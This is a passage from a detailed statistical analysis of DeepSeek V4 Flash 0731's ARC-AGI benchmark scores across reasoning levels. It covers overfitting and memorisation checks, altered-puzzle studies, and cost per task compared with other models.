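| Agents' Last Exam | 15.8 | 25.2 |
| AutomationBench Public | 10.8 | 25.1 |
| DSBench-FullStack | 37.0 | 68.7 |
| DSBench-Hard | 25.8 | 59.6 |

These are DeepSeek's own measurements. The company ran the public coding tests at the Max level with its own harness, which it had not yet released, and the two DSBench tests are internal. Still, the ten-point rise on Artificial Analysis's index is strong evidence that the model improved considerably. Longer reasoning does not seem to explain the improvement, since Joos reports that the new version uses 12% fewer tokens than its predecessor.

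The gains on agent tasks are weak evidence of improvement on grid puzzles. A model that improves from 7.3 to 54.4 on a coding test may have become better at reasoning, but it may also have learned to use tools properly, check the results of commands and carry on after an error. V4 Flash has no tools and gets no feedback in the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tests, so much of what it learned about agent work would not help.

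DeepSeek has published no ARC-AGI result to compare with ARC Prize's. Neither the model card nor *DeepSeek-V4* includes ARC-AGI among its tests, and the paper compares the preview's modes on 22 other tests. This suggests that the company was not using ARC-AGI to promote the model.

### What the levels add to the scores

On ARC-AGI-2, the verified score rises by 10.0 points from Low to High and by another 5.4 from High to Max. On ARC-AGI-1, the gains are 3.0 and 2.0 points. According to the notes to ARC Prize's leaderboard, scores typically flatten out as models reason for longer. However, the two steps may not add equal amounts of reasoning, so the scores alone do not show how quickly the benefit declines.

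Moving from Low to Max reduces the failure rate from 16% to 11% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 54.0% to 38.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The reduction in percentage points is about three times as large on ARC-AGI-2, and much of that difference arises because the model fails so few ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Relative to the failure rate at Low, the reduction is about three tenths on both benchmarks, so Max may be just as useful on the few ARC-AGI-1 tasks that are difficult for the model.

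In DeepSeek's results for the preview, the benefit of more reasoning also depended on difficulty. The preview's High and Max modes correspond most closely to Low and High in the July model. On Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, V4 Flash scored 19.1% in High and 33.0% in Max. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Max improved the score only from 87.4% to 88.1%. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge of many subjects, Max scored slightly lower than High, at 86.2% compared with 86.4%. *DeepSeek-V4* concludes that Max does better than High on the most challenging tasks.

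### Results on individual public tasks

The verified scores do not show whether a higher level solves the same tasks as a lower one and then some more, or a partly different set. For the public tasks, ARC Prize's results page has a pass or fail for each task at each level, and the totals are as follows:

| Level | ARC-AGI-2, 120 public tasks | ARC-AGI-1, 400 public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 72 (60.0%) | 379 (94.8%) |
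| High | 65 (54.2%) | 370 (92.5%) |
| Low | 51 (42.5%) | 372 (93.0%) |

On ARC-AGI-2, the order is the same as in the verified scores and the gaps are similar. On ARC-AGI-1, Low did as well as High, and even solved two more tasks. A breakdown by task shows how much the levels overlap:

| Levels that solved the task | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 40 | 354 |
| Max and High, not Low | 16 | 11 |
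| Max only | 10 | 4 |
| Max and Low, not High | 6 | 10 |
| High and Low, not Max | 3 | 3 |
| High only | 6 | 2 |
| Low only | 2 | 5 |
| None | 37 | 11 |

The model solved 17 of the 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks at one reasoning level but failed them at a higher one, including 11 that it failed at Max. This would not happen if each task simply required a certain amount of deliberation, because every task solved at one level would also be solved at the levels above it. The other 103 tasks fit that pattern, though they include 37 that the model failed at every level.

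At least one level solved 83 of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, or 69%. This figure overstates the model's ability because it allows six attempts at each test input instead of two. The 37 tasks that the model never solved are more informative. It failed them even with six attempts, so most of them probably need something other than a little more luck or deliberation.

### Which differences are larger than chance

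All three reasoning levels were run on the same tasks, so we can compare them in pairs. Only the tasks that one level solved and the other didn't help show which of the two is better. If the levels were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to be solved by either one.

Max and High disagreed on 25 of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, of which Max solved 16 and High solved 9. A fair coin tossed 25 times gives a split at least this uneven, in one direction or the other, about 23% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and a common convention treats values under 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. For Max and Low, the split was 26 to 5, which a fair coin would match only about once in 5,000 tries. The table gives the results for every pair, with the number of tasks that only the first level solved, followed by the number that only the second solved:

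| Pair | ARC-AGI-2 | p-value | ARC-AGI-1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max and High | 16 to 9 | 0.23 | 14 to 5 | 0.06 |
| Max and Low | 26 to 5 | 0.0002 | 15 to 8 | 0.21 |
| High and Low | 22 to 8 | 0.016 | 13 to 15 | 0.85 |

On ARC-AGI-2, High and Max both do better than Low. The evidence is very strong for Max and fairly good for High. Because three comparisons give three chances of a misleading result, a cautious correction would multiply each p-value by three. The p-value for High's advantage over Low would then be about 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

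Max is probably a few percentage points better than High, but the results don't confirm it. Max solved 5.8 points more of the public tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 14 points. The gap in verified scores on the hidden tasks was almost the same, at 5.4 points. If the results on those tasks were about as variable, combining the two sets would give a gap of 5.6 points, with an interval that barely includes zero. ARC Prize would need about 480 tasks to have an 80% chance of confirming a gap of this size in a single run.

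How closely two levels agree affects the precision of any comparison between them. The correlation between Max and High across the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks is 0.58, slightly higher than the 0.5 that Miller uses as an example for two models.

On ARC-AGI-1, no two levels differ by enough to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, even with 400 tasks. The order of the results also suggests that the level mattered little there. If each task had the same chance of success at all three levels, some tasks would still be solved at some levels and not others by luck. Only about a third of these mixed results would fit the expected order, with success at Max alone or at Max and High. On ARC-AGI-1, 15 of the 35 mixed results fit that order, compared with about 12 expected by luck, so the levels behaved almost as if they were interchangeable. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder test, 26 of 43 fit,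 compared with about 14 expected by luck, so the levels were clearly not interchangeable there.

The verified ARC-AGI-1 scores rise with each reasoning level, but they come from only 100 tasks. If the five-point gap between Low and Max represents five whole tasks, the p-value would be 0.06 even in the most favourable case, where Max solved everything Low did and five more. That gap alone is too small to establish that Max is better.

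### Why Max can miss a task that a lower level solves

Longer reasoning can make a model less accurate. A model that has to keep looking for unchecked assumptions is more likely to find an odd rule that also fits the examples, such as "fill the column, but only in grids of three rows", and might abandon the right answer. It also has more chances to make a mistake, since it can get a digit wrong each time it copies a grid in its reasoning.

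*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, an earlier model, had a "sweet spot" for reasoning length, beyond which more reasoning could make performance worse. The model also tended to return repeatedly to ideas it had already explored, which kept it from trying new ones. V4 Flash is much newer and was trained differently, so it may not have the same problems.

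The model card on Hugging Face recommends a maximum output of 384,000 tokens for High and Max. If a tester sets a lower limit, the model may use all of it on reasoning and stop before it has written an answer. This would affect Max more than the other levels.

But chance could produce the same results even if more deliberation never did any harm. Suppose V4 Flash is certain to solve 42 of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks and certain to fail 28, and that on each of the remaining 50, High has a 50% chance and Max has a 60% chance. On average, Max would solve 72 tasks and High would solve 67, with 15 solved only by Max and 10 only by High. This is close to the actual split of 16 to 9, although in this example Max is at least as likely as High to solve each task.

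Some of the results look more like luck than an effect of the reasoning level. The model solved six ARC-AGI-2 tasks at Low and Max but failed them at High. If more deliberation helped on these tasks, High should have done at least as well as Low, and if it hurt, Max should have done no better than High. A moderate amount of deliberation could be worse than either a little or a lot on some tasks, but chance is a simpler explanation.

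A single run at each level cannot show whether extra deliberation caused Max to miss the 11 tasks that a lower level solved, because it records only one outcome per task, not the probability of solving it. Anyone could test this by running those tasks, say, ten more times at both Max and the level that solved them. The comparison would have to exclude the original results. The tasks were selected because Max failed them, so it was probably unlucky on some of them and would do better on a second try for that reason alone. If a lower level still came out well ahead on a particular task, the extra deliberation would be the likely cause. At about $0.04 per attempt, the experiment would cost less than $10.

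## Public and hidden tasks compared

On ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 did no better on the Public Evaluation tasks than on the hidden ones. If its training had included ARC-AGI material, the model could have scored well without being good at unfamiliar puzzles. In the simplest case, it would have memorised tasks from the Public Evaluation sets and done better on those than on the hidden tasks.

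This comparison would miss another kind of overfitting. A model trained on huge numbers of generated puzzles may do equally well on public and hidden tasks, because both resemble its training data. The scores cannot show whether V4 Flash was trained this way.

### The size of the gap

The public figures below are the pass rates counted in the previous section, and the hidden figures are the verified scores.

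| Test and level | Public | Hidden | Public minus hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, Max | 94.8% | 89.0% | +5.8 points |
| ARC-AGI-1, High | 92.5% | 87.0% | +5.5 points |
| ARC-AGI-1, Low | 93.0% | 84.0% | +9.0 points |
| ARC-AGI-2, Max | 60.0% | 61.4% | −1.4 points |
| ARC-AGI-2, High | 54.2% | 56.0% | −1.8 points |
| ARC-AGI-2, Low | 42.5% | 46.0% | −3.5 points |

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* limits how far apart the two scores can be for a result to be accepted. On ARC-AGI-1 the limit is 10 points, and ARC Prize expects the public score to be higher because the public tasks are easier. On ARC-AGI-2, where the sets are much more evenly matched, the limit is 3 points. The policy applies these limits only to systems that outsiders submit, not to models that ARC Prize selects itself, but they are still a useful reference.

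V4 Flash is within the range at every level on ARC-AGI-1, and at High and Max on ARC-AGI-2. At Low on ARC-AGI-2, it falls outside the range by half a point. Its score there is higher on the hidden tasks than on the public ones, whereas memorising the public tasks would make the public score higher.

The public ARC-AGI-2 figures may also be slightly too low for a fair comparison, because they come from pass or fail marks. If a pass requires every test input to be right, these marks are stricter than the official scores, which give partial credit. About a third of ARC-AGI-2 tasks have more than one test input, so perhaps 15 of the 48 public tasks that the model failed at Max do. Half credit on six of them would raise the public score from 60.0% to 62.5%, just above the hidden score. The effect on ARC-AGI-1 should be much smaller, because its tasks typically have a single test input, according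 to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the tests.

### How much the ranges can detect

The 3-point range for ARC-AGI-2 is too narrow for sets of 120 tasks. If a model solves about 60% of the tasks, the difference between its scores on two such sets has a standard error of 6.3 points, so the scores would differ by more than 3 points about six times in ten even if the sets were equally hard and the model had memorised nothing. Chollet and colleagues expect a difference of less than one point when there is no overfitting, but that can only hold as an average over many models or runs. So V4 Flash's near miss at Low is no cause for concern, and its passes at High and Max are only mildly reassuring.

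The comparison is still informative about large-scale memorisation. Suppose the model had memorised a fraction m of the public tasks and could solve 61.4% of the others, the same as its hidden score. Its public score would then be

public score = m + (1 − m) × 0.614

If V4 Flash had memorised half the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, it would score about 81%, far above its actual 60.0%. Memorising a tenth would give about 65%, which is too close to the actual score to rule out memorisation on that scale. Allowing for chance and for the stricter marking of the public tasks, V4 Flash is unlikely to have memorised more than about a third of them.

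The 10-point range has the opposite weakness on ARC-AGI-1. A model that scored 89.0% on the hidden tasks and had memorised every public task would have a gap of only 11 points, barely outside the range. The actual gap of 5.8 points could come from easier public tasks, memorisation or both.

Extra reasoning should help less on the public tasks if the model has memorised their answers. On ARC-AGI-1, moving from Low to Max reasoning adds 1.8 points on the public tasks and 5.0 on the hidden ones. Memorisation could cause this, but so could easy public tasks that leave little room for improvement, and 100 hidden tasks are too few to establish a difference of about three points. On ARC-AGI-2, the same change adds 17.5 points on the public tasks and 15.4 on the hidden ones, so extra reasoning helped about equally on both.

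ARC Prize tracks the gap between public and hidden scores over time because a narrowing gap can mean that hidden tasks have leaked. V4 Flash did slightly better on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks than on the public ones at all three levels. Stricter marking of the public tasks and chance are enough to explain differences this small. A leak could in principle also explain them, but there is no other evidence of one.

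### The case that frontier models have overfitted

Hidden tasks protect a test against memorisation, but ARC Prize believes that leading reasoning models now bypass this protection, perhaps without their developers intending it. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can solve puzzles that differ somewhat from those in their training data. A developer therefore doesn't need the hidden tasks themselves, only enough practice puzzles that most hidden tasks closely resemble at least one of them.

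Such puzzles are easy to mass-produce. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The developer can then repeat the process with the improved model. ARC Prize estimates that this method can produce millions of tasks.

A generator could produce variants of the puzzle in which coloured cells fill their columns. The cells might instead fill rows or diagonals, stop at obstacles, or change direction when a grey cell appears in a corner. A model trained on all of these might solve a new combination by recognising its parts, with little need to work out an unfamiliar rule. This would help it equally on public and hidden tasks, so the gap between its two scores would stay near zero.

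Practice is harder to detect on ARC-AGI-2 because its public and hidden sets are closely matched, and the more alike the sets are, the more evenly practice helps on both. ARC Prize now recommends that hidden tasks differ in kind from any published examples.

Generated puzzles have proved useful in competition. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 contest, relied heavily on them and scored 24% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks with a model of only 4 billion parameters. Vahdati and colleagues report that the winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach that score. NVARC also trained its model further on each test puzzle, so its score does not show how much the generated puzzles contributed on their own.

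### What the Gemini 3 evidence shows

ARC Prize's direct evidence that a leading model was trained on ARC material comes from its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. While reasoning about a puzzle, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. The prompt does not give these colours. Two different colours picked at random from ARC's ten would both be right about once in 90 tries, and magenta is an unlikely default choice, so Gemini 3's training data almost certainly included ARC material.

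The model's knowledge of the colour code does not show how much it had practised. The code is public, so a model could learn it from web pages, papers or computer code about ARC without training on any generated puzzles. Knowing the code also does little to solve a task, since the rule would be the same if 3 stood for purple. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how much this kind of overfitting helps, or tell whether it was deliberate.

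There is more direct evidence that some developers train on ARC tasks. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI trained o3 and Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. This is allowed, since ARC Prize publishes training tasks for that purpose. None of this evidence is about DeepSeek.

### Whether broad practice still counts

One reply is that a model that solves unseen puzzles has generalised, however much it practised beforehand. Every hidden task has its own rule, which the model still has to find from a few examples. People also bring experience to the puzzles, having spent years learning about objects, shapes and counting. Chollet and colleagues accept part of this argument. They describe reasoning models as genuine progress and credit them with some fluid intelligence, but they believe overfitting has helped the models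 on these tests.

But Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns, which depends on how much it has practised. If a model needed a million similar puzzles to do about as well as the untrained volunteers, it learned far less efficiently than they did, even though each of its answers was a real solution to a new problem.

V4 Flash's score of 61.4% is good evidence that it can solve new puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2, however it was trained. The score is much weaker evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar problems in general, because heavy practice on similar puzzles could have produced a skill that works only on these grids. One way to find out is to change the puzzles and see whether the model can still solve them.

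### Replacing the digits

The simplest change is to the symbols. After finding in the ConceptARC study that models often exploited the arbitrary colour numbers, Beger and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment on the public ARC-AGI tasks in which they replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. The rules and layouts stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at medium effort, took each version twice:

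| Public set | With digits | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

Scores fell by an average of about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 points on ARC-AGI-2. The authors conclude that models such as GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the usual digits by training on ARC tasks, so standard scores overstate their more general ability.

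The drop on ARC-AGI-1 is too large to be chance, but ARC training is only one possible cause. Training data also contains many other grids of digits, in spreadsheets, mathematics and computer code, and far fewer grids of punctuation marks. Punctuation may also be harder for the model to process if its software splits it into tokens less regularly. Shuffling the digits, so that 3 becomes 7 and 7 becomes 1, would be a better test because it would break the ARC colour code while keeping a kind of text that is common in training data.

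### Fresh puzzles

Another approach is to write new puzzles. For *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell and their team at the Santa Fe Institute made 50 by hand, a set they call P-ARC. They showed each one to colleagues who had not written it and kept it only if at least one of them solved it. They then gave five models a single attempt at each puzzle, in two separate runs, and did the same with the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1:

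| Model | ARC-AGI-1 training tasks | P-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 31.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 24.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 17.0% |

Every model scored between 24 and 53 points lower on the new puzzles. Overfitting may explain part of this, but the new puzzles are also harder. Beger and colleagues judge their difficulty to be between that of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they did not measure how often people solve them. The ARC-AGI-1 training tasks are probably easier than that test's hidden tasks.

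A comparison with hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks is more informative. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), measured 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the hidden set, almost the same as the model's 64.0% on P-ARC. If P-ARC really is easier than ARC-AGI-2, the model should have scored higher on it, so the similar scores could be a sign of overfitting. However, CAISI ran the model at its maximum reasoning level, while the P-ARC test used low effort with a large token budget, so the two scores cannot settle the question.

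*PotARCin* also tested whether models could use a rule in ways other than producing an output grid. They had to write a program for the rule, tell correct examples from faulty ones, invent a new example, repair a damaged one and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models passed all five exercises for 21% to 58% of the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks and 1% to 8% of the P-ARC tasks.

These results fit the idea that practice at producing output grids yields a narrow skill. But part of the drop occurs because five exercises give a model five chances to fail. If success on each exercise were independent of the others, the models would have passed all five for only 8% to 40% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and they did better than that. The study also has no results for people on the same exercises, and people might also find it easier to complete a grid than to write a program for it.

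### Evidence about DeepSeek's models

None of the studies with altered or fresh puzzles included a DeepSeek model. The closest outside evidence is CAISI's test of the larger V4 Pro in April 2026. At its maximum reasoning level, V4 Pro scored 46% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, 17 points behind Claude Opus 4.6. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it scored 90% to Claude's 91%. DeepSeek probably had not trained the April model heavily on ARC-style puzzles, since that should have made ARC-AGI-2 one of its better tests.

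The remaining explanation is the training DeepSeek did afterwards. ARC Prize lists the August version of V4 Pro at 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2, about 15 points above CAISI's figure for the April version and almost level with V4 Flash 0731 at 61.4%. The two organisations calculate scores differently, so the true improvement may be smaller or larger. It could come from better general reasoning, which DeepSeek's gains on coding and other agent tests make plausible. It could also come from practice on generated puzzles. DeepSeek has not disclosed the July training data, but it did not use ARC-AGI to promote the model, which makes deliberate tuning to the test somewhat less likely.

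Outsiders could investigate this because V4 Flash 0731 has open weights and P-ARC is free to download. P-ARC came out in September 2026, after DeepSeek had released the model, so its puzzles are very unlikely to have been in the training data. A score near Claude Opus 4.6's 64.0% would be good evidence that V4 Flash's skill extends to puzzles by other designers, but one near GPT-5.4's 31.0% would be harder to interpret because P-ARC's difficulty has not been measured. Running the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with shuffled digits would avoid that problem, because shuffling doesn't change a puzzle's difficulty for a solver that treats the digits as arbitrary labels.

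## Cost per task and comparison with other models

Several models released within a few weeks of DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 did about as well on ARC-AGI-2, but the DeepSeek model was unusually cheap. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 60.4% at $1.59 per task. V4 Flash scored 61.4% at $0.04, about a fortieth of the cost. These costs reflect retail prices at the time of the test, and DeepSeek more than doubled its prices within weeks. At the new prices, the same run would have cost two to five times as much.

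### How ARC Prize calculates the cost

The bill for a run depends on how much text the model reads and writes:

cost per task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / number of tasks

The input is the prompt containing the puzzle, and the output includes the model's written reasoning and its answer grid. ARC Prize uses the provider's public prices, regardless of what the provider spends to run the model. The example configuration in *arc-agi-benchmarking*, the guide to ARC Prize's testing software, lists one price for input tokens, one for output tokens and the date of both prices.

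In June 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (Zieminski, 2026) confirmed the same prices on 5 August. ARC Prize had published its results by 7 August, so it almost certainly used these prices.

At $0.28 per million output tokens, $0.04 buys about 143,000 tokens. ARC Prize rounds to the nearest cent, so the true cost could be from $0.035 to $0.045, or 125,000 to 161,000 tokens. For ARC-AGI-1, $0.02 buys about 71,000 tokens, with a range of 54,000 to 89,000. These estimates are slightly too high because they assume the whole bill was for output.

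The input can't have cost much. If a task has three example pairs and every grid has the maximum 30 rows and 30 columns, the prompt contains seven grids, including the test input, or 6,300 cells. At two tokens per cell, one for the digit and one for the comma, the prompt is about 12,600 tokens long and costs $0.0018. If the hidden tasks have the same mix of test inputs as the tasks ARC Prize tested on people, the average task has about 1.35 test inputs. With two attempts at each, the model would read 2.7 prompts per task. Even if every task were this large, the input would cost only about half a cent per task, and most grids are much smaller.

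Dividing 143,000 tokens by 2.7 gives roughly 53,000 tokens per attempt. That is about a seventh of the 384,000 tokens DeepSeek allows in one answer, so V4 Flash probably finished most attempts well below that maximum. Because this is an average, a few attempts may still have hit a limit.

ARC Prize's results page for the model gives costs only for the Max level and has no token counts. High and Low were probably cheaper, but the levels do not set a fixed amount of reasoning, so they may not have been. The 120 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks cost between $4.20 and $5.40 in total at Max, so a lower level could have saved a few dollars at most.

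### Why the cost does not measure computation

ARC Prize plots scores against costs on its leaderboard because it considers solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources" part of intelligence. A retail price is a crude measure of resources, since it also reflects the provider's profit margin, its competitors' prices and its need to manage demand.

DeepSeek's own prices show the problem. A later version of DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, from early September 2026, lists much higher prices for the same model and charges double at peak times. The last two rows of this table estimate what ARC Prize's run would have cost at each price, treating the whole bill as output:

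| | Early August | September, off-peak | September, peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million input tokens | $0.14 | $0.22 | $0.44 |
| Million output tokens | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| ARC-AGI-1 task at Max | $0.02 | about $0.05 | about $0.09 |
| ARC-AGI-2 task at Max | $0.04 | about $0.09 | about $0.19 |

The peak price applies for seven hours each weekday, from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC. During those hours, the same puzzle and answer cost twice as much as they do off-peak.

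The price of the larger model, V4 Pro, has varied even more. A million output tokens cost $3.48 when CAISI tested the model in April, and $0.87 in June. By September the price was $1.98 off-peak and $3.96 at peak times. A cost per task is therefore meaningful only with the date of the price used to calculate it.

Energy use can't be worked out from DeepSeek's prices, because it depends on the hardware and on how many requests a server processes at once, and the prices show neither. Token counts are not a consistent measure of computation across models, because a large model generally does more computation per token than a small one. The cost per task also leaves out training, including the post-training that produced the July model. For users who run V4 Flash on their own machines, the cost depends mostly on the hardware and how heavily they use it.

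Cost per task is a better comparison than token price alone, since models differ in how much text they generate. CAISI compared V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on seven tests, counting only the questions that both models answered correctly. V4 Pro had a lower output price but a higher input price, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more, depending on the test. ARC Prize uses a simpler method, dividing the total cost by the number of tasks, so long failed attempts also raise a model's cost per task.

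### Models from the same weeks

ARC Prize's index gives one score per test for each entry. The table shows a selection of models listed between mid-July and the end of August 2026, in order of their ARC-AGI-2 scores:

| Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Difference from V4 Flash on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 97.5% | 90.4% | +29.0 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 95.5% | 84.6% | +23.2 |
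| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 87.5% | 67.1% | +5.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 91.0% | 65.8% | +4.4 |
| V4 Flash 0731 | DeepSeek | 89.0% | 61.4% | – |
| V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek | 90.5% | 61.3% | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 91.2% | 60.4% | −1.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 94.5% | 60.4% | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 90.7% | 59.6% | −1.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 87.2% | 52.6% | −8.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 87.5% | 42.4% | −19.0 |
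| Inkling Small | Thinking Machines | 84.0% | 40.1% | −21.3 |

As explained earlier, two models' ARC-AGI-2 scores must differ by nearly 9 points to rule out chance. V4 Flash is therefore clearly behind Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and clearly ahead of Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling Small. Its lead over Grok 4.5 is borderline. The other six models scored between 59.6% and 67.1%, too close to V4 Flash's score to tell which model is better.

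The index does not include costs or reasoning levels. According to ARC Prize's separate pages for V4 Flash, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, their scores in the index come from their Max levels. Levels with the same name are not reliably comparable across developers. At Low, Kimi K3 scored 12.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and V4 Flash scored 46.0%, though their scores were within a percentage point of each other at High and Max.

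#### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the most useful comparison because its cost is known and, like V4 Flash, it has open weights. According to ARC Prize's *Kimi K3* (2026), it was the highest-scoring open-weight model the foundation had tested on either set of puzzles as of 31 July. V4 Flash scored one point higher on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize appears to list the public tasks in the same order on both models' pages, so their results can be compared task by task. At Max, the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks divide as follows:

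| Solved by | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both models | 55 |
| V4 Flash only | 17 |
| Kimi K3 only | 13 |
| Neither | 35 |

A split of 17 to 13 could easily be chance, so neither model is demonstrably better. The correlation between their results is 0.49, almost exactly the 0.5 assumed for the 9-point threshold. The models also struggle with many of the same tasks. Kimi K3 solved only six of the 37 tasks that V4 Flash failed at every reasoning level.

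On the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, Kimi K3 scored 94.5% and V4 Flash scored 89.0%. This 5.5-point gap would be at the threshold for statistical significance if the two models' per-task results had a correlation of 0.5. But each model solved 379 of the 400 public tasks, so any advantage Kimi K3 has is small.

Kimi K3 cost between 35 and 45 times as much as V4 Flash per ARC-AGI-2 task. The ratio is a range because V4 Flash's cost is rounded to $0.04. On ARC-AGI-1, where Kimi K3 cost $0.77 per task, the ratio was between 31 and 51. ARC Prize does not show how much of the difference comes from higher token prices and how much from longer answers. At DeepSeek's September prices, Kimi K3 would have cost about 17 times as much as V4 Flash on ARC-AGI-2 off-peak and 8 times as much at peak, assuming Moonshot AI's prices stayed the same.

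#### The other models at about the same score

V4 Pro 0813 scores almost the same as V4 Flash on these puzzles, but DeepSeek charges three times as much per token for it. V4 Pro would have to use about a third as many tokens to cost the same. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* also describes V4 Pro's lead over V4 Flash in independent tests as narrow.

GPT-5.6 Luna may be a closer competitor on price. According to the same article, after OpenAI cut its prices, Luna became cheaper per task than V4 Pro 0813 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, with nearly the same ability. DeepSeek's models are therefore not always the cheapest at their level. But the index covers other kinds of work, and V4 Pro is more expensive than V4 Flash, so this comparison doesn't show whether Luna could match V4 Flash's $0.04 on grid puzzles.

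#### Claude Opus 5

Claude Opus 5 came out a week before V4 Flash and is clearly better at the puzzles. Its 29-point lead on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks is more than five standard errors, even if the two models' results are uncorrelated. On the public tasks, it solved 114 of 120 at Max, and V4 Flash solved 72. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives no dollar cost and says only that the cost was slightly higher than for earlier leading models.

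A user could try to close this gap by running V4 Flash many times on each task and submitting the two most common answers. At August prices, about 40 attempts per task would cost as much as one Kimi K3 run. This would probably help on tasks that the model solves only some of the time, but many tasks seem to be beyond it. Its three levels together solved only 69% of the public tasks. More runs would raise that figure, but probably not to the 95% that Claude Opus 5 achieved.

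V4 Flash is good value for users who can accept a failure rate of nearly 40% or check the answers cheaply, but its low price is of little use to anyone who needs the harder puzzles solved.

### How costs have fallen

The best results of 2025 were both lower and more expensive:

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task | Cost relative to V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 24% | $0.20 | 5 times |
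| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | 55 times |
| GPT-5.2 (X-High) | 52.9% | $1.90 | 48 times |
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $31 | 775 times |
| V4 Flash 0731 (Max) | 61.4% | $0.04 | – |

*ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* (Knoop, 2025) gives the figures for NVARC and Claude Opus 4.5, and the blog post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* gives those for GPT-5.2. V4 Flash scored 8.5 points higher than GPT-5.2 and 7.4 points higher than Poetiq's system, but both leads are slightly too small to rule out chance. The safer conclusion is that V4 Flash did at least as well as these two systems at a tiny fraction of their cost. About eight months separate V4 Flash from the two systems.

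NVARC's result is less comparable because it comes from the competition on the Private set. Its $0.20 covers computing time rather than tokens. The competition rules also excluded large commercial models, so the team had to use a small one, and V4 Flash's higher score does not show that it is better engineered.

On ARC-AGI-1, the 2024 preview of OpenAI's o3 scored one point less than V4 Flash. The $20,000 per task mentioned earlier is a very uncertain estimate because OpenAI never set a retail price for that version. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* estimates $200 per task for a more economical setting and says that the full setting used about 172 times as many resources. That would come to $34,400 per task, but the article gives $3,400. Even $3,400 is 170,000 times what V4 Flash cost per task.

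The model also costs much less than the people who tried the puzzles. ARC Prize paid its volunteers $5 per task, plus $115 to $150 for showing up, according to the blog post on the human baseline. The attendance fee alone comes to between $4 and $6 per test pair, since an average session had about 26 pairs. But these payments were meant to attract volunteers to a test centre, so they are a poor guide to the cost of having people solve such puzzles routinely.

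### DeepSeek's results over time

When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, DeepSeek's reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.3%, according to Data Phoenix. The leading American models scored only slightly higher.

ARC Prize's index starts in June 2026 and has no entry for the April 2026 preview of V4 Flash. A score for the preview would be a useful next result. Only the post-training changed in July, so comparing the two scores would show fairly directly how that change affected performance on ARC-AGI.

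The best substitute is CAISI's April test of V4 Pro, in which V4 Pro scored about 15 points lower than V4 Flash 0731. CAISI ran the model on rented hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings, after first reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results to check that the model was working properly. A faulty setup is therefore unlikely to explain the low score.

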